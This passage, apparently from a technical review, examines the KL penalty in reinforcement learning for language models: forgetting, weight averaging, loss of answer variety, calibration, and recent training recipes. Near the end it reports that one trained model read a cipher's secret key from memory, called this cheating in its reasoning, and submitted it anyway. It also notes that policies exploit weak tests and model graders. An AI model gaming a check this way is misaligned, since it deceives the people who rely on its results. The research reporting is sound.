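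Reinforcement learning weakened InstructGPT's existing abilities much more than those of these later models, and one likely reason is the reward. Both 2025 studies used verifiable rewards. Once all of a policy's answers to a question are correct, they receive the same reward, and GRPO has nothing left to reinforce. A learned reward model can almost always score some answer higher, so the policy keeps changing. The proof by Shenfeld and colleagues covers only right-or-wrong rewards. Chen and colleagues found in a simulation that reinforcement learning also causes forgetting when the new behaviour is far from anything the model already does.

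The baselines also differed. The 2025 studies measured losses relative to the chat models they started with, whereas OpenAI compared InstructGPT with a pretrained model, so its figures include the damage from supervised fine-tuning. The finding that on-policy training protects old abilities is therefore well supported for verifiable rewards but much less so for RLHF.

### Averaging the weights

Another remedy leaves the training alone and changes the finished model. The developer takes the weights from before and after RLHF and averages them:

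averaged weights = (1 − α) × weights before RLHF + α × weights after RLHF

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, measured forgetting during RLHF with learned reward models, mainly on OpenLLaMA-3B, a 3-billion-parameter open model. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension declined steadily, while common-sense question answering first improved and then declined. Every remedy they tried lost some reward in preserving old abilities. Averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF offered a better trade-off than nearly all the others, which included early stopping and penalties on the size of the weight changes.

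They also compared averaging with PPO runs at KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A larger coefficient reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging preserved much more at the same reward. They left out smaller coefficients because PPO collapsed at those values before reaching its best reward. Averaging also takes less compute to tune, because a developer can try many values of α on one finished model, whereas each new β needs a new training run.

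Mixing in pretraining text worked less well for Lin and colleagues than for OpenAI. It beat averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on common sense and translation, even with four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. They suggest that their sample of pretraining text, well under 1% of the full data, was too small to cover every ability. They also tested the method mainly with rejection sampling, while OpenAI used PPO.

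Their refined version of averaging divides the network's layers into three groups and gives each its own α. They applied it to two public 7-billion-parameter chat models trained with DPO, with an average α of 0.2. Under their formula, the weights from after preference training then count for only a fifth of the total:

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 (%) | Reading (F1) | Common sense (%) | Translation (BLEU) |
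|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| The same, averaged | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| The same, averaged | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every score improved, but most of the gains are small and reported without error bars. The comparison also omits the models' scores before preference training, so it doesn't show how much of the performance lost in that training was restored by averaging.

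It isn't clear why averaging works so well. Unlike the KL penalty, it alters the network's behaviour on all inputs, including those absent from training, but that alone doesn't seem to explain its success, because penalties on weight changes do the same and did worse. Shenfeld and colleagues also later found that the size of the weight change is a poor predictor of forgetting. Lin and colleagues propose that chat and the older tasks share basic features in the early layers, so combining two versions of those layers helps both. In support of this, they found that averaging only the first eight of the model's 26 layers raised both the reward and the benchmark scores. Other researchers have averaged policies trained for different objectives but, as Lin and colleagues note, did not measure the alignment tax.

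## Less varied answers and amplified majority preferences

A benchmark score measures the quality of a model's answers but not their variety. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* repeats a well-known complaint that ChatGPT seems to know only a handful of jokes. Researchers call this mode collapse because the model's answers cluster around one or a few modes, which are peaks in a probability distribution.

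A model's answers can vary within a prompt, when people ask the same question many times, or across prompts, when they ask different questions. A model that has one joke about coffee and another about cats, and always tells each the same way, has lost variety only within prompts. Anthropic's early policies lacked variety across prompts, since they recommended therapy in reply to almost any sensitive message.

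### Summaries before and after RLHF

The most detailed early measurements come from *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), which scored the diversity of sets of answers in three ways. The wording score counted distinct sequences of one to five tokens, adjusted for length. The meaning score used a separate network to turn each answer into a vector, then subtracted the average cosine similarity between the vectors from one, so identical answers scored zero. The logic score used a classifier to judge whether sentences from two answers contradicted or implied each other, and contradictions raised the score.

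Variety within a prompt was measured by drawing 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and scoring each set of 16. Variety across prompts was measured by taking one answer per prompt and scoring the 500 together.

Their main model was LLaMA 7B, which they trained to summarize Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with PPO at β = 0.05. GPT-4, standing in for human judges, rated the RLHF summaries higher than the SFT ones, even on news articles, which neither model had trained on. But within a prompt, the RLHF summaries varied much less in wording and meaning. Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with OPT, an older family of open models. These are the scores for the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters:

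| | SFT | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Within a prompt: wording | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Within a prompt: meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Within a prompt: logic | 0.06 | −1.54 |
| Across prompts: wording | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Across prompts: meaning | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Across prompts: logic | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The 16 summaries of each post had become nearly identical, while summaries of different posts differed nearly as much as before. LLaMA and most of the smaller OPT models lost only a little variety across posts, so the evidence for collapse across posts is much weaker. Choosing the best of 16 SFT summaries with the same reward model caused no such loss of variety in LLaMA's wording or meaning, which suggests that the reward model alone was not responsible.

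It isn't clear how far this applies to chat. When Kirk and colleagues applied their diversity measures to instruction-following models, they found no meaningful difference between SFT and RLHF. They suspect this is because the measures suit outputs of about a sentence, and because RLHF models write longer answers.

Kirk and colleagues also tested whether a stronger penalty would preserve variety, using β values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. As β rose, summaries of the same prompt became less varied and generally worse. This seems to conflict with theory, because a higher β should have kept the policy closer to the varied SFT model. The most likely explanation is that PPO ended up far from the optimum at high β, though they don't offer an explanation themselves. The sweep covers one model and one task, so it shows that raising β can fail to preserve variety, but not that it usually does.

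### Where recent models lose variety

Outsiders can rarely examine a commercial assistant partway through training. The Olmo 3 models are an exception among recent chat models, because their developers released a copy from every stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 of these copies, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. They drew 16 answers per prompt and measured variety in meaning. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety:

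| | Think (reasons before answering) | Instruct (answers directly) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38 | 34 |

The reinforcement learning stage used verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. A third group of models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, also without a penalty, and kept 93% of their variety. A KL penalty on reinforcement learning therefore can't explain any of the loss of variety in Olmo 3, and most of that loss happened before any preference training.

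Karouzos and colleagues point to the training data as an explanation for the lost variety. The Think model was trained to imitate about 2.3 million answers from just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct model started from the Think model's SFT version, and further SFT on answers from more sources recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety. Both QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had been through reinforcement learning, so some of the narrowing may have begun in those models and passed to Olmo through their answers.

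Some of this variety was not worth keeping, because it came from wrong answers, which differ in many ways and become rarer as models improve. On a Python programming test, 38% of the drop remained when Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, compared with 83% on a test of following instructions. For stories, they calculated an effective number of different answers, which is 1 if all 16 are alike and 16 if they are unrelated. It fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, yet a judge model preferred the later stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. The stories' vocabulary became more varied, so counting distinct words would not have revealed the drop.

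Collapse is easiest to see when the right behaviour is to choose at random. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls when every option should have been equally likely. On some prompts the top option led by more than 14 nats, which means odds of over a million to one. Doubling the sampling temperature halves a 14-nat lead, but the odds are still about 1,100 to one.

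*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models have the opposite problem on some datasets, where their outputs vary more than the human data they should match.

### What the optimum does to a 60–40 preference

Olmo 3 shows that variety can disappear without a KL penalty. Whether RLHF with a penalty also removes it depends largely on β. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model gives each half the time. A perfectly accurate reward model then scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405 points.

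At β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the even odds by 1.5 and gives A 60% of the time, which matches the human split. At β = 0.02, the value OpenAI used for InstructGPT, it multiplies the odds by 1.5⁵⁰, or more than 600 million, so it almost never gives the answer that two in five people prefer.

The penalty does little to stop this because the KL divergence is small. A policy that always gives A is 0.69 nats from the even reference. At β = 0.02, the penalty subtracts 0.014 points from the objective, while the average reward rises by 0.20.

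Real training runs stop well before reaching such odds, and developers often rescale the rewards. Halving every score in this example would make the odds at β = 0.02 about 25,000 to one.

### Built to collapse?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual settings have this effect in general. They start from the ratio of two answers' probabilities under the optimal policy and consider three cases.

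If the reference model gives two answers equally often, a small difference in reward determines which one the trained model favors. At β = 0.001, the coefficient DeepSeek used for R1, an answer whose reward is 0.1 points higher becomes about 2.7 × 10⁴³ times more likely than the other.

If two answers have the same reward, as correct answers to a maths problem usually do, the optimal policy keeps them in the reference model's proportions whatever β is. For example, if the reference model uses one method a fifteenth as often as another, the optimal policy does too.

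If two answers differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which one the optimal policy favours. In one simulation, a common answer had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference, while a rarer one had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two should be equally likely when β equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in log-probability, 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The optimal policy did favour the common answer at β = 0.15 and the rarer one at β = 0.10.

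The case with equal rewards supports the paper's title less well than the other two cases do. GX-Chen and colleagues count a policy as diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. A policy that keeps two correct methods in a ratio of 15 to 1 fails that test, even though it has lost no variety among correct answers.

The pressure toward less varied answers comes from maximizing reward, not from the KL penalty. Korbak and colleagues pointed out that maximizing reward with no penalty leads to a single answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward and treats the KL term as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) goes further and offers a proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimum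 gives some probability to every answer that the reference could give. But that condition holds even when one answer is favored over another by 600 million to one, so the proof does not rule out a severe loss of variety.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the equal-reward case by training Qwen2.5-3B to output a 1 or a 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model favoured.

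This result goes beyond their theory, which predicts that the optimum keeps the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s and gives no reason for any run to settle on 2. A more likely cause is the way the algorithm learns, since the more common of two correct answers can displace the other, much as in the stalled training that Huang and colleagues studied. The 2026 conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, attributes the collapse to the objective regardless of the algorithm. That claim holds when β is small and rewards are unequal, but this experiment doesn't demonstrate it.

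### Giving every good answer the same probability

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy that changes only the rewards. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the answers in a batch that reach it, the one most likely under the reference model becomes the anchor, z. Every good answer y then receives a new reward:

new reward = r(z) + β × log( π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) )

In the formula for the optimal policy, the added term cancels the reference model's probability for y, so all the good answers become equally likely. The adjustment can be tiny. If the reference model gives 1 nine times as often as 2, a bonus of 0.022 for the rarer answer is enough at β = 0.01. With this change, in many of the runs on the 1-or-2 task, the model learned to give both answers about equally often.

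They also tried it on chat prompts, training Qwen3-1.7B against a learned reward model. The comparison method was RLOO, a relative of REINFORCE that compares each answer's score with the average of the others. The last two columns are two versions of the remedy, which differ in the direction of the KL penalty:

| | Before training | RLOO | Remedy, KL(policy ‖ reference) | Remedy, KL(reference ‖ policy) |
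|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from a separate reward model | 1.17 | 1.28 | 1.45 | 1.60 |
| Number of distinct answers | 4.01 | 3.88 | 4.14 | 4.62 |
| Variety in meaning | 0.220 | 0.192 | 0.186 | 0.193 |

The standard error on the number of distinct answers is about 0.25, so only the last column shows a clear gain over RLOO. The answers became less varied in meaning in every run. RLOO itself hardly reduced the number of distinct answers, so there was little loss to reverse.

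The remedy also depends heavily on the reward model's accuracy. Open-ended prompts have a vast number of possible answers that the reference model would almost never write. If the reward model wrongly scores some of them above the threshold, the new reward raises them to the same probability as the best ordinary answer, whereas the usual penalty discourages them.

### Does the direction of KL matter?

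A common explanation of mode collapse is that RLHF uses the "mode-seeking" direction of KL. The term comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one, such as a curve with one peak to a target with two. Minimizing KL(fit ‖ target) places the curve on one peak, because the curve avoids regions where the target has little probability. Minimizing KL(target ‖ fit) spreads the curve over both peaks and the gap between them, so people call that direction "mass-covering".

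A language model can represent many peaks, so this reasoning carries over poorly. With enough flexibility, minimizing either divergence leads to the target itself. In RLHF, reversing the penalty also changes the target. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum under KL(reference ‖ policy):

π(y) = β × π_ref(y) / ( Λ − r(y) )

The constant Λ is larger than the highest reward, and its value makes the probabilities add up to 1. Applying both formulas to the 60–40 example gives the share of answers that go to B, the minority's choice:

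| β | Penalty on KL(policy ‖ reference) | Penalty on KL(reference ‖ policy) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 11% |
| 0.02 | under one in 600 million | 2.4% |

Both penalties amplify the majority as β shrinks, and both keep the reference model's proportions when rewards are equal. GX-Chen and colleagues are therefore right that the direction doesn't by itself cause or prevent collapse. They conclude that β and the relative sizes of the rewards and reference probabilities matter more. Direction still makes a large difference to the rarest answers at small β, since KL(reference ‖ policy) grows without limit as the policy's probability for an answer approaches zero. A few hundred samples will include an answer with a 2.4% share but not one with a share of one in 600 million.

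Developers who used GRPO's original penalty may have unintentionally changed the direction of the KL divergence. If so, the optimum at small β is less extreme than the usual formula implies.

### Preference collapse

The 60–40 example assumed an even reference model, which is rarely realistic. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that otherwise the reference model's own bias persists, even when the reward model captures human preferences perfectly. Here is the same 60–40 preference at β = 1:

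| Reference model gives A | Optimal policy gives A |
|---|---|
| 90% | 93% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 20% | 27% |
| 1% | 1.5% |

In the last row, most people prefer A, but the policy almost never gives it. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse. More comparisons or a better reward model wouldn't help, because the reward is already correct. They also show that replacing KL with another divergence from the same broad family does not remove the bias.

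Lowering β weakens the reference model's influence but exaggerates the majority preference, and no single β can reproduce human proportions across many prompts. A β of 0.23 would restore the 60–40 split in the 20% row, but the 1% row would need 0.08, and no positive β would work for the 90% row.

Xiao and colleagues looked for the problem in Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B by drawing two answers to each prompt. The reference model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that differences in length caused this, since each extra token makes an answer less probable. The effect of length makes the odds between two particular texts a poor measure of how often a model expresses a minority view, and so does the fact that the same opinion can be worded in thousands of ways. Xiao and colleagues cite more direct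 evidence from Santurkar and colleagues, who found in 2023 that language models often put over 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion.

### A regularizer that matches preferences

To remove the bias, Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with the negative log-probability of the answer under the policy:

maximize E[ r(x, y) − log π(y | x) ]

The optimal policy is then proportional to exp(r) and does not depend on the reference model, and a 60–40 preference produces a 60–40 policy. This is the same as keeping the KL penalty's entropy bonus at β = 1 and dropping its reward for text that is likely under the reference model.

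On its own, it fails much as Ziegler and colleagues' entropy bonus did. OPT-1.3B reached a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. A perplexity of 2,344 means the model was as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing evenly among 2,344 tokens. Nearly all possible strings are meaningless, and without a reference model nothing steers the policy away from them.

Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the new term only where the reference model's probability is above a threshold, and use the ordinary KL penalty elsewhere. They then measured the KL divergence between the policy's preferences within pairs of answers and the reward model's. Lower is better:

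| | Mismatch with reward model | Length (tokens) | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, KL penalty | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, matching | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B, KL penalty | 1.16 | 110 | 6.81 | 1.85 |
| OPT-1.3B, matching | 0.68 | 229 | 7.08 | 1.71 |

The mismatch fell by 29% and 41%. Entropy also fell, even though the new term is meant to reward it. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold concentrates the policy on text that is already likely under the reference model. The answers also more than doubled in length. If the entropy figures are per-token averages, as their size suggests, the longer answers could still contain more variety in total. The tests compare the policy with a reward model, so they don't show whether people would find the answers more representative.

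Matching how often labelers choose each answer is also the wrong goal for some questions. If 40% of labelers choose a false answer, a model shouldn't give it 40% of the time. Some disagreement presumably comes from carelessness or misunderstanding. The case for matching is strongest where the disagreement reflects taste or values.

### Do labelers favour familiar text?

A rival explanation places the cause in the comparisons themselves. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, a tendency they call typicality bias. They model the reward as the true quality of an answer plus a bonus for being likely under a pretrained model:

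r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α × log π_ref(y | x)

They estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the more typical answer got the higher helpfulness rating. It tended to, and α was 0.57 ± 0.07 when one pretrained model was used to measure typicality and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

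Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives:

π⋆(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp( r_true(y) / β ), where γ = 1 + α/β

Without the bias, equally good answers would keep the same ratios they had in the reference model, but the bias exaggerates those ratios by raising them to the power γ. If the reference model produces one joke 1.5 times as often as another that is just as good, and γ is 5, the ratio becomes 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. A stronger KL penalty, meaning a larger β, reduces this effect by bringing γ closer to 1.

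The size of the effect is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues measured typicality as an average per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, an α of 0.57 per token is only 0.0057 in the formula. Even if helpfulness ratings and reward scores had the same units, γ at β = 0.02 would then be about 1.3, or 2.4 for a 20-token joke. Typical text may also be clearer, and people who rate it as more helpful for that reason aren't biased. The bias probably exists, but these figures don't establish that it is the main cause of collapse. It also can't directly explain why Olmo 3 lost variety during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training.

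The paper's practical proposal, which doesn't depend on its theory, is to ask for several answers with their probabilities, for example five jokes instead of one. On creative writing tasks, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as a direct request and recovered about two-thirds of the pretrained model's variety. The tests included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, which were leading assistants in 2025. Direct requests to name a US state kept producing the same few, such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed states with probabilities, its average probabilities over ten trials were only 0.12 nats from the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text.

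Training can therefore make a model's answers less varied without removing its ability to give varied ones. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when the model is used can't solve the problem alone, but the change they tested was suppressing the model's reasoning, which is different from asking for several answers at once.

### Calibration

Sharper probabilities also affect how reliable a model's confidence is. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 measured calibration before and after post-training, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The pretrained model was almost perfectly calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.007. After post-training with PPO, the gap was 0.074. OpenAI didn't report β for GPT-4, so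 the comparison doesn't show what the penalty contributed.

Under the formula for the optimal policy, training distorts the model's probabilities even if the reward is perfectly accurate. Suppose that on a group of questions the model can't tell apart, it gives one option a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.3, and these match how often each is right. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the two options earn 0.7 and 0.3 on average. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy chooses the first option 99.2% of the time. This improves accuracy, because always choosing the likelier option is right most often, but the model now gives that option a probability of 0.992 when it is right only 70% of the time. A larger β reduces the distortion, though no finite value removes it.

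*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, describes the same pattern: pretrained models are often well calibrated, and RLHF skews their probabilities towards the more likely answers. An assistant can also state its confidence in words or numbers, which need not agree with its token probabilities. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) cites Zhou and colleagues' 2024 finding that language models tend not to express uncertainty, and Lovering and colleagues' 2025 finding that the models' numerical estimates are poorly calibrated. The close match on US states may therefore be a favourable case, because state names are very common in web text.

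## Slower learning, and what replaces the penalty

The KL penalty also slows learning, because it deducts reward for text the reference model would rarely write, even when that text leads to the right answer. The deduction matters most for behaviour a starting model seldom shows, such as long chains of reasoning or tasks that take dozens of tool calls.

### What the anchor costs

Suppose that the policy should stop and check its work at ten points in a maths solution, and that the reference model starts a check at each point only one time in a thousand. If training makes the policy check every time, its KL divergence grows by 10 × log(1,000), or 69 nats. With the penalty in the reward and InstructGPT's β of 0.02, this lowers the reward by 1.38 points. A correct answer usually adds 1 point, so checking would reduce the total reward even if it turned every wrong answer into a right one. At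 a β of 0.001, the penalty for checking is only 0.07 points.

The size of the penalty also depends on the reference model. If SFT has already raised the rate of checking to 30%, the same habit adds only 12 nats of KL divergence. The penalty is therefore largest when reinforcement learning starts directly from a pretrained model.

With a right-or-wrong reward, the formula for the optimal policy gives the accuracy that fully successful training would reach. The odds of a correct answer are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(1/β):

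| Reference model solves the problem | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 45% | 99.96% | over 99.99% |
| 1 time in 100 | 7% | 99.6% | over 99.99% |
| 1 time in a million | under 0.001% | 2.2% | 99.8% |

A small β makes the optimum only slightly worse, because the policy can become accurate with the least KL divergence by keeping the reference model's correct answers and dropping the rest. In real training, the divergence exceeds this minimum because the policy's wording also drifts in ways unrelated to correctness. The small penalties for this drift add up over tens of thousands of tokens.

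The penalty can also make up a growing share of each update as training goes on. When all the sampled answers to a prompt are correct, the reward gives GRPO no learning signal, but the penalty still pulls the policy back toward the reference model. More prompts reach this state as the policy improves.

Training runs have also become much longer. InstructGPT's run used 256,000 answers, and Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, reports more than 100 million for Beam, an open model from October 2026. A KL penalty that suits a short run may hold back learning in one that long.

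Dropping the penalty does not solve the separate problem of finding good behaviour. *KDRL* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that reinforcement learning uses samples inefficiently when the starting policy rarely produces high-reward answers.

### Why a checked answer needs less of an anchor

The main argument for the penalty in RLHF is that a learned reward model becomes unreliable on text unlike its training data. A program that compares a final answer with the correct one doesn't have this weakness, because it checks only the answer, however strange the reasoning before it. Lambert therefore considers verifiable rewards like this much less prone to overoptimization, and the penalty's role is shrinking as developers use more of them. Reinforcement learning with such rewards also tends to cause little forgetting even without a penalty, which removes another reason for having one.

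DeepSeek's report on V3.2 fits this account. The company found that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in maths.

Still, a "verifiable" reward is only as reliable as the check behind it. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on computer terminal tasks, using test programs to decide whether the model had succeeded. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to review their 14,601 automatically generated tasks. It judged that 76.4% had tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and that another 10.9% gave away the answer or the tests. It found no problem in only 7.7%. They then used the same model to repair most of the faulty tasks and dropped the others.

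A KL penalty would have been a poor substitute for those repairs, because a shortcut such as reading a file that contains the answer uses ordinary commands that the reference model could easily have written. One of their trained models took a similar shortcut in a later test that asked it to break a cipher. It read the secret key from the program's memory, described this in its reasoning as cheating, and submitted the result anyway, but the test was strict enough to give it a zero.

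No program can check whether advice is tactful or an explanation is clear, so training for chat still relies on learned judgments. The original argument for an anchor therefore still applies. Lambert says in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026) that developers now rely heavily on language models as graders where no such check exists. Policies can exploit these graders too, as the creative-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues showed.

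### Recipes that drop the penalty

DAPO, which researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in March 2025, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems without a KL penalty. They argued that RLHF is meant to adjust a model without moving it far, but a model that learns long reasoning has to move far, so the penalty was unnecessary. They measured the effects of several other changes one by one, but not the effect of removing the penalty.

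Open-Reasoner-Zero, also from 2025, does include such a test. Its developers ran PPO directly on pretrained Qwen models and compared versions with the penalty in the reward, in the loss, and absent. The version without a penalty did best. They also noted that dropping it leaves less to tune and frees the memory that the reference model would occupy. Because these runs started from pretrained models, they tested the penalty where it hinders learning most.

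Both projects produced research models, but the 2026 examples include widely used assistants. In a lecture on regularization, Lambert reports that the Chinese company Z.ai removed the KL term from GLM-5's training "to accelerate RL improvement", and that Moonshot's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have no KL penalty or reference policy. These models show that developers can build a strong assistant without the penalty. Lambert doesn't compare runs with and without it for either company, so the examples don't show how much the developers gained by leaving it out.

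The TMax recipe is smaller but better documented. Ivison and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 9B for up to 500 steps, with 32 attempts at each of eight tasks per step and up to 64 tool calls per attempt. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work in a command-line terminal, rose from 21.0% to 33.0%. They set the KL coefficient β to zero, although the open package their software extends has a default of 0.05.

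They had tried a small penalty. Runs often collapsed after about 300 steps, and the penalty made these collapses less severe but lowered the overall reward. The paper gives neither the β they tried nor the size of either effect. Their way of choosing a final model also favours the unpenalized runs. They evaluated every 100 steps and kept the best version, so they lost little if a run collapsed at step 400. A late collapse is much more expensive for a company whose run occupies thousands of processors for weeks, and accepting some loss of reward to avoid one might be reasonable.

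Training without the penalty did not obviously damage related skills. In the first version of the paper, the trained model's score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, rose from 44.0% to 53.5%, and its score on the AIME maths competition rose from 73.3% to 91.1%. Ivison and colleagues did not test how well it held a conversation.

### Evidence for keeping it

ProRL, NVIDIA's 2025 recipe for long reinforcement learning runs, kept the penalty. It started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned long reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1. ProRL argues that the case against the penalty came largely from runs that began with pretrained models, and that drifting can do more harm to a model that already reasons coherently. Its disagreement with Open-Reasoner-Zero is therefore partly about the starting model.

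ProRL trained for more than 2,000 steps and found that the KL term could eventually dominate the loss, so that the policy almost stopped changing. To fix this, ProRL periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimizer's running averages. It also adopted several of DAPO's other changes, so the run's success can't be credited to the penalty alone.

The asynchronous experiments by Shah and colleagues are more direct evidence, since runs with a penalty stayed stable while runs without one did not. Along with the TMax collapses, they suggest that the penalty helps when the samples come from an outdated policy. But the danger in those runs was a mismatch between the policy that generated the answers and the policy being trained on them. Penalizing distance from a frozen copy of the starting model controls that mismatch only indirectly.

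### Measuring from the policy that wrote the samples

Large training systems use separate programs to generate answers and to update the weights. Even with identical weights, the two programs compute slightly different probabilities because they round numbers differently. In asynchronous training, the answers also come from older weights, which could be up to four steps behind in TMax.

Small errors matter more in long answers. If the two systems' log-probabilities differ by a random 0.01 nats or so per token, the differences add up to about 1 nat over 10,000 tokens and 2.6 nats over 65,536, the longest sequence TMax allowed. The probability of the whole answer is then typically wrong by a factor of 2.7 at 10,000 tokens and 13 at 65,536. Ivison and colleagues saw no instability in pilot runs with fewer than five turns, but instability grew after ten. Lambert's November 2026 talk shows data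 from one day of a Microsoft training run in which software engineering tasks typically took 249 turns.

PPO's clipping already limits the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when sampled. But a ratio is a noisy measure for rare tokens, where a tiny rounding error can double it. Divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), which Qi and colleagues introduced in 2026 and TMax uses, looks at total variation instead. The total variation between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Computing it exactly takes the whole vocabulary, so TMax uses a binary version that treats every token except the sampled one as a single alternative. The sum then reduces to:

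binary total variation = | current probability − probability when sampled |

If this exceeds a threshold, which TMax set to 0.1, the software masks the token, meaning that the token contributes nothing to the update. For tokens whose probability training is trying to raise, the two rules work out as follows:

| Probability when sampled | Current probability | Ratio | Difference | PPO clipping, ε = 0.2 | DPPO, threshold 0.1 |
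|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 3.0 | 0.002 | Stops | Continues |
| 0.50 | 0.58 | 1.16 | 0.08 | Continues | Continues |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.19 | 0.15 | Continues | Stops |

DPPO lets the probabilities of rare tokens grow and restrains large shifts among common ones. The binary version misses any change among the tokens that the policy did not sample. In the first version of their paper, Ivison and colleagues found that DPPO limited the collapse they had seen with GRPO. They also credited larger groups of attempts and higher numerical precision in the model's last layer.

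GLM-5 uses a method called IcePop for the same purpose. *Multi Teacher On Policy Distillation (MOPD)* describes it as a mask, added to PPO's clipped objective, that drops any token where the gap between the two systems is too large. Two other 2026 models, MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron-Cascade 2, also use it.

Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) gives the company's version in full. It computes the log-ratio between the current policy and the one that generated the answers, and sets a token's policy gradient to zero if the log-ratio falls outside a fixed interval. PPO stops a token only when the update would push it further away, whereas Moonshot's mask applies in both directions. A token that has become too likely therefore gets no correction from a bad reward either. The formula has another term that can supply one:

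−τ × ( log[ π(y) / π_old(y) ] )²

Here π_old is the policy that generated the batch, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The term penalizes drift from π_old, and its gradient is much like that of a KL penalty. Lambert's description of Kimi as having no KL penalty therefore needs qualifying, because Moonshot dropped the frozen reference but still penalizes drift. Moonshot says the mask was essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls, but publishes no figures for runs without it.

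Researchers have not settled how wide these limits should be. In *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) criticize using one threshold for every token, because the normal size of the ratio varies systematically from token to token. They propose scaling the limit with entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty.

### Small steps still add up

Limiting how much the policy can change in each step keeps the gradient estimates reliable, because their calculation assumes that the samples are representative of the policy being trained on them. Like PPO's clipping, this limit does not bound the policy's total distance from the starting model.

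TMax's threshold lets a token's probability rise by up to 0.1 before a new policy supplies the samples, and by the same amount again in each later round. A token that starts at 0.01 could therefore reach 0.91 after nine rounds, which is 4.5 nats above its starting log-probability. PPO's clipping at ε = 0.2 would limit it to about 0.05 over the same nine rounds. The threshold only permits this growth, and at a low learning rate most tokens will move far less. But if a flawed reward favours the token in every round, the threshold won't reverse the increase.

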